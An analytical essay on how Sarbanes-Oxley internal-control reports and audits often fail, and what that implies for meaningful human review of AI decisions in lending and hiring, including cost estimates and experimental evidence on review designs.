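At most companies whose controls had failed, management signed a report saying that the controls were effective. These companies provide the useful evidence, because an honest executive and a dishonest one sign the same report when the controls work. Investors can't measure a company's controls themselves, so they rely on the report that management signs each year under Section 404(a) and, at larger companies, on the auditor's opinion.

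### What companies reported before they restated

When a company restates its accounts, researchers can check the control reports it signed while the accounts were wrong. Rice and Weber did this in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012) for companies whose errors they could link to weak controls, so every company in the sample should have reported a material weakness at the time. Only 32.4% did, according to their summary, and the share fell over the years they studied. The other companies told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors agreed.

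An executive may sign a false report without knowing about the weakness, or may know and keep quiet. Restatements alone can't show which happened, but differences in which companies reported weaknesses suggest that motives mattered. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditor large fees for other services. They were more likely to report one if they had recently changed their managers or auditor, perhaps because newcomers can blame a weakness on their predecessors. Large companies also reported less often, though their weaknesses may be harder to find.

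Chan, Lee and Seow (2008), in *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, found a similar pattern in the first year of reporting. They compared 56 companies that admitted a weakness only in an amended report with 344 that admitted one in their original report. The late reporters tended to be larger, to use a Big Four auditor and to pay that auditor relatively more for non-audit work. Their audit committees met less often.

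The 32.4% figure probably makes reporting look worse than it was. A company that reports a weakness promptly may repair it before an error occurs, or its auditor may check more transactions and correct the error before publication. Such a company never restates, so it never enters the sample. Weaknesses are also easier to recognise in hindsight, because a published error is evidence that a control failed. But about two-thirds of the companies in the sample gave investors no warning in the cases where they most needed one.

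### Who paid for the bad news

Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu then studied whether companies faced consequences for not reporting material weaknesses. Their 2015 paper, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, covers 659 companies that restated their financial statements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness before restating and 525 had not. When they restated, 314 of the 525 admitted to one.

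The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports that companies that had warned investors mostly fared worse than those that had stayed silent. The opposite should have happened if regulators and investors punished false reports. Companies that had given warnings were about 6% more likely to face action by the SEC and 5–10% more likely to face a class-action lawsuit. They were also 15–26% more likely to replace their chief executive or chief financial officer within a year, and 6–9% more likely to change auditors. The comparison allowed for the size and length of the misstatement and for the fall in the share price. Even where there was evidence of deliberate misstatement, the researchers found no sign that silent companies were punished more heavily.

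They suggest that an executive who has reported a weakness can't easily claim later to have known nothing about it.

Suppose a chief financial officer suspects that nobody is checking the sales figures from one subsidiary. If she investigates and reports a weakness, she upsets investors now and will find it harder to defend herself if an error comes to light. If she investigates and hides what she finds, she takes a serious risk. A Global Compliance News commentary on the study warned that the SEC would quite likely act against people who deliberately withheld a known weakness. If she never investigates, she can sign a clean report that she believes is accurate.

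Signers therefore have more incentive to avoid learning about failures than to lie about them. SOX tries to prevent this by making top officers certify that they have evaluated the controls, but a superficial evaluation leaves prosecutors little to use.

The evidence that warning of weak controls increased the penalties is weaker than the evidence that staying silent did not increase them. The companies that gave a warning may have had worse controls in ways the researchers could not measure. Some boards may have replaced the finance chief to repair the controls, which is bad for the finance chief but good for the company. The study also covers only companies that restated, so it leaves out the main benefit of honesty, fixing a problem before it causes an error. Still, an executive deciding what to sign would have seen little evidence of a penalty for signing an inaccurate report.

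### Why an honest report is worth having

The reports that do admit weaknesses are informative. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) found that companies with weak company-wide controls were more likely to be found later to have committed fraud. This was not obvious in advance, because top managers can override even good controls.

A 2015 draft of the paper by Donelson and colleagues covers 14,093 auditors' opinions on controls for 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 reported a material weakness. The researchers looked for frauds revealed within the next three years, counting settled shareholder lawsuits and federal enforcement actions that alleged deliberate misreporting. They matched 1,406 of the opinions reporting a weakness with 1,406 clean opinions on companies of similar size, complexity and financial health. Fraud emerged after 2.49%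 of the opinions reporting a weakness and 0.92% of the clean ones, or about 35 cases against 13.

In the draft, the association between reported weaknesses and fraud came entirely from company-wide weaknesses, such as incompetent accounting staff or problems with the integrity of senior managers. A weakness in one process, such as recording sales, did not predict fraud by itself. Among 27 frauds already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, only five were in the area where the auditor had found it. An investor who read about a weak accounting department would therefore have had reason to worry about all the company's figures.

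Rice, Weber and Wu's results suggest another explanation. If reporting a weakness makes a lawsuit or an SEC case easier to bring, more frauds will come to light at companies that report weaknesses, even if they commit no more fraud than others. Donelson and colleagues tried to rule this out by dropping cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the reported weakness, and the association remained. Companies with reported weaknesses also had more of the unusual accounting patterns that tend to accompany manipulation, which don't depend on anyone bringing a case.

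A reported weakness is still a poor warning of fraud. More than 97% of the adverse opinions in the matched comparison were not followed by a known fraud. Auditors had reported a weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds in the study, according to the finance magazine CFO, so the other 91 followed clean opinions. Over 90% of the cases named the chief executive or finance chief, the people who sign for the company.

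Clean opinions on companies with hidden weaknesses would also have made the study's two groups look more alike than they were, so the gap in fraud rates might have been wider if every company had reported honestly.

### When management and the auditor always agree

The SEC found only two disagreements between management and auditors in its recent data. This agreement could mean that auditors make management more honest, or that management would have reported the same things without them.

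Management and the auditor would agree in either case because of how companies prepare these reports. If management leaves out a weakness that the auditor found, auditing standards require the auditor to disclose the omission. An executive who insisted that the controls were effective would publish that claim beside the auditor's contradiction. The SEC also counted each company's last amended report, so if management and the auditor first disagreed and then revised their reports, they would be counted as agreeing.

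Other evidence somewhat supports the first explanation. According to the SEC, its staff's 2011 review of research concluded that auditors' tests had generally led to the disclosure of weaknesses that management had not disclosed. But that research came mostly from the early years, and the 2020 exemption brought no significant change in reported weaknesses.

The restating companies that Rice and Weber studied suggest that management and auditors can agree and both be wrong. If an auditor accepts the company's favorable view of a weak control, perhaps to keep a client, their two reports will match, just as they would if the auditor had forced the company to admit the weakness.

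To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what management had concluded before hearing from the auditor. A bank that hired an outside assessor could easily record its own conclusion first, by writing down how many of the model's mistakes it believed its loan officers caught. Anyone could then compare that number with the assessor's result.

### Companies that report failure every year

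Disclosing ineffective controls evidently doesn't shame many small companies into repairing them. About a quarter of non-accelerated filers, the small companies exempt from the outside test, reported ineffective controls every year from 2021 to 2024. Of the non-accelerated filers that reported ineffective controls for 2024 and had data for all four years, more than two-thirds had reported them every year.

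The share of weaknesses that go unrepaired could be lower than two-thirds, because a count taken in a single year overrepresents long-lasting problems. Suppose that each year ten companies report a weakness once and then fix it, while another ten begin reporting one and continue for 12 years. In any given year, 130 companies report a weakness, and 90 of them, or 69%, have done so for at least four years. Yet half of all the companies that ever reported a weakness would have fixed it after one report. The SEC's figures also show only that a company's controls were ineffective each year, so it may have fixed one weakness and developed another.

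Even so, a quarter of all non-accelerated filers is a large group, and reporting ineffective controls did not lead them to fix those controls. Many probably can't afford the extra accountants they need, and their investors may have come to expect the problem. Among companies reporting ineffective controls for 2024, the four-year share was about 30% at accelerated filers and 11% at large accelerated filers. Auditors test the controls at most companies in these two groups, which may encourage repairs, but larger companies also have more money to spend on repairs.

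When a company discloses a failure without fixing it, investors can still pay less for its shares or buy something else. Disclosure would be little help to a wrongly refused loan applicant. If a bank reported for the fourth year running that its loan officers missed most of the model's mistakes, she might try another bank, but the report would not correct her refusal.

### When employers decide whether the law applies

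New York City has tried a disclosure rule for AI in hiring. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tools.

The law applies only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its recruiters' role. In practice, each employer decides whether the law applies to it.

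In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The researchers could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its recruiters' judgement carried enough weight for the law not to apply, or might be hiding a bad result. They call this "null compliance". SOX avoids most of this ambiguity because a public company must file a control report whatever it thinks of its own controls, and anyone can see if the report is missing.

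The published audits report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail that test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit.

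Those clients may have chosen sensibly. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result without violating it. Publishing nothing may still be safer. The fine for a single continuing violation can reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a ratio of 0.7 would give the plaintiff evidence. Executives with weak accounting controls faced much the same choice.

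Enforcement has done little to change this. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

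All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the agency was not checking employers that had published nothing. It agreed to review audits more thoroughly but declined to set up a process for finding violators that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm advises employers on such audits and benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency has since become more aggressive in general, which could eventually change employers' calculations.

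### The person nearest the machine

A reviewer who has clicked "reviewed" has stated that they looked, so they can't avoid blame by not knowing about a problem, as companies often can.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. They believed that a valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

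The person blamed for an automated system's failure may deserve some of that blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But federal investigators found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company supervised its drivers poorly. Punishing the driver may have been fair, but it did not correct those failures.

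A loan officer who gets ten seconds per file is in a worse position than a driver who chose to look at a phone. If a wrongly refused applicant sues, the bank can produce a log with the officer's name on it. The bank set the workload and chose the model, but the log records neither decision.

### What an honest entry costs

Fear of blame might make officers more willing to overrule the model. But when the model recommends a refusal, it probably makes them less willing, because the bank can see only some of their mistakes.

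| | The model was right to refuse | The model was wrong to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts the refusal | Nothing happens | The bank seldom finds out |
| Officer overrides it and approves the loan | The borrower defaults on a loan the officer approved | The borrower repays, like most borrowers |

An officer who overrides a refusal faces scrutiny if the borrower defaults but gets little recognition if the borrower repays. Accepting the refusal is safe for the officer unless the applicant complains. Officers who care only about their own records therefore have reason to override almost no refusals. They may also prefer not to write down their doubts, because a note such as "credit report looks out of date" beside an accepted refusal would be the best evidence against them.

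The incentives differ where errors become known. If a doctor signs off on a model's wrong diagnosis and the patient gets worse, someone may well ask why the doctor agreed. The prospect of blame could then encourage doctors to check carefully, if they have the time and information to do so.

The bank has its own reasons to prefer a log with few overrides. Suppose its model refuses an applicant because of a car loan the applicant has already paid off, and a loan officer overrides the refusal. The override helps that applicant, but it is also evidence that the model may be using old credit reports. If the bank does nothing, any later applicant refused for the same reason can argue that the bank knew about the problem. The bank would not face that argument if the officer had accepted the refusal.

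If the bank formally tested its officers with 300 wrong refusals and they corrected only 60, it would know that they missed 80% of the model's errors. It could use the result to retrain them or give them more time. But the result could also help a refused applicant's lawyer, and in Europe it might help show that the refusals were really automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. If the bank never ran the test, it could point to trained officers and a complete set of sign-offs, and hardly any law on human review would require it to do more.

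Rice and colleagues want regulators to enforce honest reporting more strictly, but concede that this is hard because assessing controls takes a lot of judgement. Proving that an executive knew about a weakness is harder still. A regulator could much more easily establish whether a bank had tested its reviewers. If failing to test carried a heavier penalty than reporting a bad result, the bank would no longer be safer not knowing how well its reviewers perform.

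## What the controls cost and how they turn into box-ticking

A bank also saves money by never testing its reviewers. Companies have complained about the cost of Section 404 since 2004, but that cost is hard to establish. The same firm audits the accounts and the controls together and charges one fee. Inside the company, the same accountant may prepare for the controls audit and do ordinary bookkeeping.

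### What each estimate counts

Two official estimates of the cost of 404(b), the outside test, are almost the same size but measure different things. In 2019 the SEC put the total cost at $210,000 per company per year. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) looked only at audit fees, which rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, at 98 companies in the year they lost their exemption.

The GAO figure leaves out staff time and consultants, so it could be too low. It could also be too high, because many companies lose the exemption by growing, and larger companies cost more to audit. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that fees were 19% higher without the exemption. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 in the year before companies lost the exemption, partly because some companies pay their auditor for a rehearsal. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

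Estimates that add the company's own costs are much higher. In an SEC survey, companies reported spending $759,000 on auditors, outside vendors and staff in their first year under 404(b). Susan Chaplinsky and colleagues, who put the audit fees alone at about $100,000 a year, treated the survey figure as an upper limit because it includes start-up costs. A 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti put internal SOX costs at about $700,000 a year for companies with one location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. But those figures include the cost of management's assessment under 404(a), which companies exempt from 404(b) also have to carry out.

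| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Audit fees for the outside test, per year | About $100,000 |
| All costs of the outside test, per year | $210,000 |
| Rise in total audit fees in the year a company lost its exemption | $219,000 (median) |
| Auditors, vendors and staff, first year | $759,000 |
| The company's internal SOX costs, per year | $700,000 to $1.6 million |

Section 404(b) may well cost some small companies more than $1 million a year, but the evidence doesn't suggest that this is typical. *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* (Ho, 2025) reports that Representative Ann Wagner, who chairs the House subcommittee on capital markets and had asked GAO for its report, said in June 2025 that it can cost a small company that much. One biotechnology company told GAO that it expected its audit fees to double from $500,000 to $1 million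 and its internal costs to rise by $400,000.

Costs tend to fall with experience, because a company has to write down its controls, separate conflicting duties and install software only once. SEC staff found in 2011 that compliance costs had dropped significantly after a steep initial rise, though regulators had relaxed the rules in the meantime. Audit fees may not fall much. In GAO's sample, they rose by a median of another $47,000 in the year after the change.

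The burden is heaviest for small companies because part of the cost is fixed. A bill of $210,000 is 2.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million and 0.02% for one that takes in $1 billion. Share prices reflected this when the SEC postponed the requirement. Ivy Zhang found in 2007 that among the smallest companies, whose median value was $22 million, those with longer postponements gained 1.3% more than those with shorter ones, or about $286,000 for a company of median value. She found no significant difference among larger companies, whose median value was $509 million.

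### Staying small and declining to volunteer

Some companies have gone to considerable trouble to stay exempt. When many do, an unusual number have a public float just below the threshold, which economists call bunching. Dhammika Dharmapala found bunching just below the $75 million line from 2003 to 2009 but almost none from 2010 to 2015. One possible reason is that since the end of 2007, companies have no longer been able to put off their own assessments by staying small. Michael Ewens and colleagues, who studied 1992 to 2018, found bunching at three regulatory thresholds. Companies stayed below them mostly by borrowing money instead of selling shares.

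A company might change how it finances itself to avoid the outside auditor's test because the test is expensive or because a manager has something to hide. Bunching just below the rule's size threshold therefore can't show whether the test is worth its cost to investors.

Exempt companies can choose to buy the auditor's opinion, but the SEC estimates that fewer than 6% did in 2024. Most evidently thought it wasn't worth the money. The SEC gives their choice some weight because managers know their own companies best, but it cautions that managers may ignore benefits to people outside the company.

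Suppose the test costs a company $210,000 and saves it $150,000, because lenders and shareholders accept a lower return when they trust the accounts. Suppose it is also worth $100,000 to others, such as investors who become more willing to buy shares in similar companies. The total benefit of $250,000 exceeds the cost, but the company would lose $60,000 by paying for the test. If every company reasons this way, almost none will volunteer for the test.

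Managers with something to hide have their own reason to decline a voluntary auditor's opinion on their controls, and the reward for getting one is uncertain. Two credit rating agency representatives told GAO that a voluntary opinion would raise their confidence in a company's reporting, while a third said it might not affect the rating.

Low take-up would be even weaker evidence about AI review. The shareholders who benefit from a controls audit own the company that pays for it, but when a bank pays an assessor to test its loan officers, much of the benefit goes to applicants whom the bank would otherwise have wrongly refused.

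### How a check becomes a form

The cost is harder to defend because not all of it pays for checking. For example, a controller might compare each month's expenses with the budget and ask about large differences. Auditors need evidence that the controller does this, and a phone call to the head of sales leaves none. So the company designs a form with a line for each expense, a box for the explanation and a space for initials. At this point the form is useful, because an auditor can pick a month, read the explanation and ask to see the invoice.

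PCAOB inspectors then review the auditor's work, mostly from the auditor's files. They may never meet the controller, but they can see a copy of the form. They can easily spot an empty box, but they need some knowledge of the company to judge whether "conference moved to March" was an adequate answer. An auditor who wants to avoid criticism therefore makes sure every box is full, and may ask the company to add a few more boxes.

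If the controller has four hours a month for the review, a form that takes half an hour leaves three and a half hours for invoices and questions, while one that takes three hours leaves only one. The auditor will notice an empty box but probably not an unopened invoice, so the controller cuts time from the invoices rather than the form. After a few years the controller may be writing "timing difference" in every box without opening anything. Everyone has responded sensibly to the person checking them, and the file looks better than it did in the first year.

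The companies and auditors that Fogarty and colleagues interviewed described the middle stage of this process, and GAO heard similar complaints from auditors, financial executives and audit committee members. One committee member said the hours auditors spent testing the company's controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and audit fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's evolving requirements, since the company had not grown nearly as much.

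PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had inspected against it consistently. Both accounts could be true, because the standard leaves auditors to judge how much evidence is enough, and an auditor who has seen a colleague criticised will probably collect more.

These complaints are better evidence that paperwork grew than that checking shrank. Some of the extra 5,000 hours may have gone into worthwhile tests, because DeFond and Lennox found that pressure from inspectors improved auditors' work on controls.

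### Replacing the first audit standard

The PCAOB's first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), took effect in 2004 and made the paperwork problem worse. Under it, inadequate documentation of a control's design was itself a deficiency, even if the control worked well. Auditors also had to follow at least one transaction of every major type from start to finish.

In 2007 the PCAOB replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 with Auditing Standard No. 5 (AS 5), later renumbered AS 2201. Under AS 5 an auditor starts with the accounts, works out where a material error is most likely, and chooses which controls to test on that basis. Suppose a company's profit depends heavily on an estimate of how many customers will pay, and it also has 40 petty cash boxes. The auditor can spend days on the estimate and largely ignore the petty cash, since even an empty box would not affect an investor.

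The change seems to have saved money. The 2011 SEC staff study found that costs, including audit fees, fell after AS 5 and new SEC guidance for management. Some of the saving would probably have come anyway as companies gained experience.

A risk-based standard saves effort by letting auditors skip some work, but the relative decline in quality that Schroeder and Shepardson found after 2007 suggests that some of them skipped too much.

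AS 5 did not end box-ticking either. The companies that complained to Fogarty and colleagues in 2018 and 2019 about endless documentation had been under the new standard for a decade. The PCAOB had removed requirements from the standard, but auditors still had to satisfy inspectors who judged them largely by their files.

### Rituals of verification

Sociologists had described this pattern long before SOX. In a 1977 paper, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Following the procedures strictly would often interfere with the work, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A school, one of their main examples, may keep careful records of its teachers' qualifications while hardly anyone watches them teach.

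Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, applied similar ideas to auditing in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He wrote mainly about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors could rarely judge medicine or teaching directly, so they examined each organisation's own systems for controlling quality. Power argued that this could reassure the public while giving it little information about the quality of the work.

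He thought audits could go wrong in two ways. An organisation might decouple the audit from its work by giving the paperwork to a special department while everyone else carried on as before. A bank has decoupled its reviews if its officers click "reviewed" while the model effectively decides. The audit might also colonise the work, so that people began to do whatever the auditors could measure. This has happened at the bank if officers spend their day writing notes for the file.

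Power's book appeared five years before SOX, so it predicts a danger but is not evidence that SOX fell into it. The idea is also hard to test, because a clean audit might mean either that the controls work or that the audit is a ritual. If an audit does find a weakness, someone determined to see ritual can explain that as part of the ritual too.

The best reply to Power is that companies found real faults by doing the early paperwork. Someone filling in a form on who enters invoices and who releases payments has to find out, and may discover that the same clerk does both. Chan and colleagues' sample alone included 400 companies that admitted a weakness in the first year of reporting.

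This limits Power's argument to later years rather than refuting it. The first time a company writes down who releases payments, it has to investigate. By the fifth year, somebody can copy last year's answer and change the date, and checking the form takes almost as long but is much less likely to reveal anything. It would become revealing again if the company bought a subsidiary or replaced its accounting software, but a yearly routine stays much the same whether or not anything has changed.

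### The proposal to exempt 1,600 more companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to restrict the outside test to companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two years running and have been filing reports for at least five years. The main threshold is now $75 million, with exceptions for low-revenue and newly public companies. The SEC estimates that 1,596 more companies would become exempt, about 60% of those that now need the test. Somewhat fewer would stop having one, because some are banks that must have a similar audit under separate rules.

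The SEC mainly argues that lower costs would encourage companies to go public and stay public. The number of companies filing annual reports on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The SEC also points out that the companies still subject to the test would account for 93.5% of the value of shares in public hands, and that ordinary audits would continue to examine the design of some controls. It cites the study by McCallen and colleagues that found no harm from the 2020 exemption. Because the newly exempt companies have had their controls tested recently, it expects any decline to be gradual.

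It estimates that the whole proposal would save a net total of about $1.9 billion a year, but that includes savings from shorter disclosures and other relief. Dropping the outside test would save the 1,596 companies about $335 million, or $210,000 each. The true figure is probably higher, because these companies are larger than the ones used to estimate the $210,000.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that many of these companies are neither small nor inexperienced. He cites GE Vernova, an energy company with about 75,000 employees and $144 billion in publicly held shares. It would become exempt because it has filed its own reports for less than five years, even though it used to be part of General Electric and an auditor already tests its controls. Reddit would qualify for the same reason. Georgiev also objects to the 93.5% figure because securities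 law protects investors in each company, not just in the market overall. He also questions whether Congress, which exempted small and newly public companies, gave the SEC authority to exempt most of the rest.

The SEC acknowledges that research is divided on why the number of public companies has declined. Some studies attribute the decline to regulation, others to acquisitions or the growth of private investment. Ewens and colleagues, who found companies bunching below the thresholds, concluded that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline.

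The proposal is easiest to defend for companies not far above the present limits, which bear a relatively heavy cost. It is hard to defend for GE Vernova, because even a $10 million bill would be less than 0.03% of its $38 billion revenue. The 2020 exemption covered companies with revenue below $100 million, so its results are almost no evidence about a company this size. The SEC could preserve most of the savings and still drop the five-year rule for companies whose controls auditors already test. Georgiev suggests something similar.

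The comment period ended on July 20, 2026. In mid-October the SEC was still finalising the rules on its 2026 agenda, according to *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?* (Ouseph, 2026). The existing thresholds apply until the SEC adopts a final rule.

### What it would cost to read the files

Human review of AI decisions can cost far more than testing controls, because someone may have to look at every case, not just a sample.

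Suppose a bank's model makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper review of each takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take 833 hours a day. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day on files, the bank needs about 119 reviewers, plus others to cover holidays and sick leave. At an assumed $40 an hour for pay and overheads, the reviews cost about $33,000 a day, or $3.33 per decision. Over 250 working days, they cost about $8.3 million.

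Whether this is good value depends on how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong in 3% of cases, an excellent reviewing team that catches 90% of the errors will correct 270 a day, at about $123 each. That seems cheap if the alternative is wrongly refusing someone a $20,000 loan. If the bank then buys a better model that is wrong in only 0.3% of cases, the same team will correct 27 errors a day, at about $1,230 each. The review still costs the same in total, but a manager looking for savings will find it much harder to justify.

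Documentation adds to the pressure. If officers must spend two minutes per case writing notes, the bank can give them seven minutes per case and hire another 48 people, or it can keep the same 119 and leave them three minutes to read each file. Keeping the same staff costs nothing extra, and the notes still make the record more impressive.

The cheapest choice is to let the officers click through cases without properly reviewing them. At ten seconds per case, 10,000 decisions take about 28 hours, a day's work for four people. The bank would save about $8 million a year, and its log would still show 10,000 completed reviews a day.

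## Design features that make a review more than a signature

A bank that spends the $8 million on real reviews still has to decide how to organise them. It will find plenty of advice, but little of it has been tested. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most safeguards without measuring their effects. The studies also seldom specified who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule the model.

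A feature reduces errors only if it raises the detection rate without raising the false override rate enough to cancel the gain. Many experiments emphasise the detection rate and provide little information about the false override rate.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

A loan officer could read the file and record "approve" or "refuse" before seeing the model's recommendation, so that the officer forms an opinion without the model's influence.

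Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The researchers called these three designs "cognitive forcing" and analysed them together.

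| | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the detection rate, though people still caught far fewer of these errors than people who had no AI. Their overall score did not improve, so they must have rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. On these averages, when the AI was right, they still answered about 33% of the questions wrong, compared with 28% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Following the AI every time would have produced a score of 75%, higher than any of these groups. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that choosing first works better than a 30-second delay.

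In a later experiment, the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the AI's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness statements, with an AI that was wrong in one of three cases. In the case the AI got wrong, 66% of those who had not yet seen its answer judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. After the first group saw the answer and could confirm or change their judgment, only 43% were correct, compared with 34% of those who saw it at the start, a difference that could easily be chance. A second experiment with 260 people also found no lasting benefit.

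Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person make the decision, the AI provide a second opinion, and someone else resolve disagreements. At the bank, a senior officer could settle any case in which the loan officer's first judgement differed from the model's, so the loan officer could not abandon a correct judgement.

Showing the officer the model's answer only when it differs from their own would not help when both make the same mistake. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 86 people decide whether two photographs showed the same person. In one version, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone (92.5%), but not significantly more often than when they saw the AI's answer from the start. When the AI was wrong, about a quarter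 of their first answers were also wrong, and in those cases they got no warning. They accepted more of the AI's errors than people who saw its answer from the start, but rejected fewer of its right answers.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder method, showing only part of an explanation so people had to work out the rest. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than with no explanation, but a full explanation worked better.

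An officer who judges first has to assess every application from scratch, which takes time and removes much of the reason for having a model. People also dislike working this way. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects users to abandon demanding systems in routine work, though professionals may tolerate them when the stakes are high. An officer who sees only applications that the model would refuse can also cheat by entering "refuse" every time. To prevent this, the bank can mix in applications that the model would approve.

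The extra work does give officers practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study could not rule out other causes for the drop, such as a change in patients. US rules require nuclear reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. A bank could similarly have its officers assess a few files a week without the model.

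### Giving reasons for agreeing

If a bank asks for a written reason only when an officer overrides the model, disagreeing takes longer than agreeing, which gives an officer with a long queue an incentive to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends asking for reasons in both cases.

The evidence that requiring written notes makes reviewers more careful is mostly indirect. Research on accountability suggests that people weigh evidence more evenly when they expect to explain their reasoning, but writing a note on the two-hundredth similar file is a rather different task. Auditors' experience with management review controls suggests that longer notes can be poor evidence of how well someone checked.

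A reason is more useful if another person can check it quickly, as with "the June statement still shows the $310 car payment". *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. The bank might therefore put the statement beside the box where the reviewer writes the reason.

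A clearer screen doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed what a task required and what an AI agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Such a screen would save the bank time, but its officers' confidence would be poor evidence that they were catching more errors.

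If officers spent two minutes writing a note on each of 10,000 daily decisions, the notes would take 333 hours a day. The bank could instead ask for a reason in one case out of 20, chosen at random just after the officer decides. That would take 17 hours a day, and officers would still have to be ready to explain every decision. The idea is plausible but unproven. Officers could paste in stock phrases or have a language model write the reason, so someone would have to check a sample of the reasons against the documents.

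### Fewer cases, chosen by risk

Reviewers who have to check every decision may do it poorly. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers used the workshops to draw up 12 design recommendations, which have not been tested.

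Concentrating on fewer cases helps only if the bank can tell which are likely to be wrong. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained at most one planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup per draft and all of them with nine.

Suppose loan officers worked the same way and had time for 90 lookups on 90 files, nine of which contained an error. One lookup per file would catch three errors. Nine lookups on each of ten files would catch every error in those ten, but if the bank chose the files at random, they would probably contain only one. Concentrating on ten files catches more errors than checking all 90 once only if those ten contain at least four of the nine errors.

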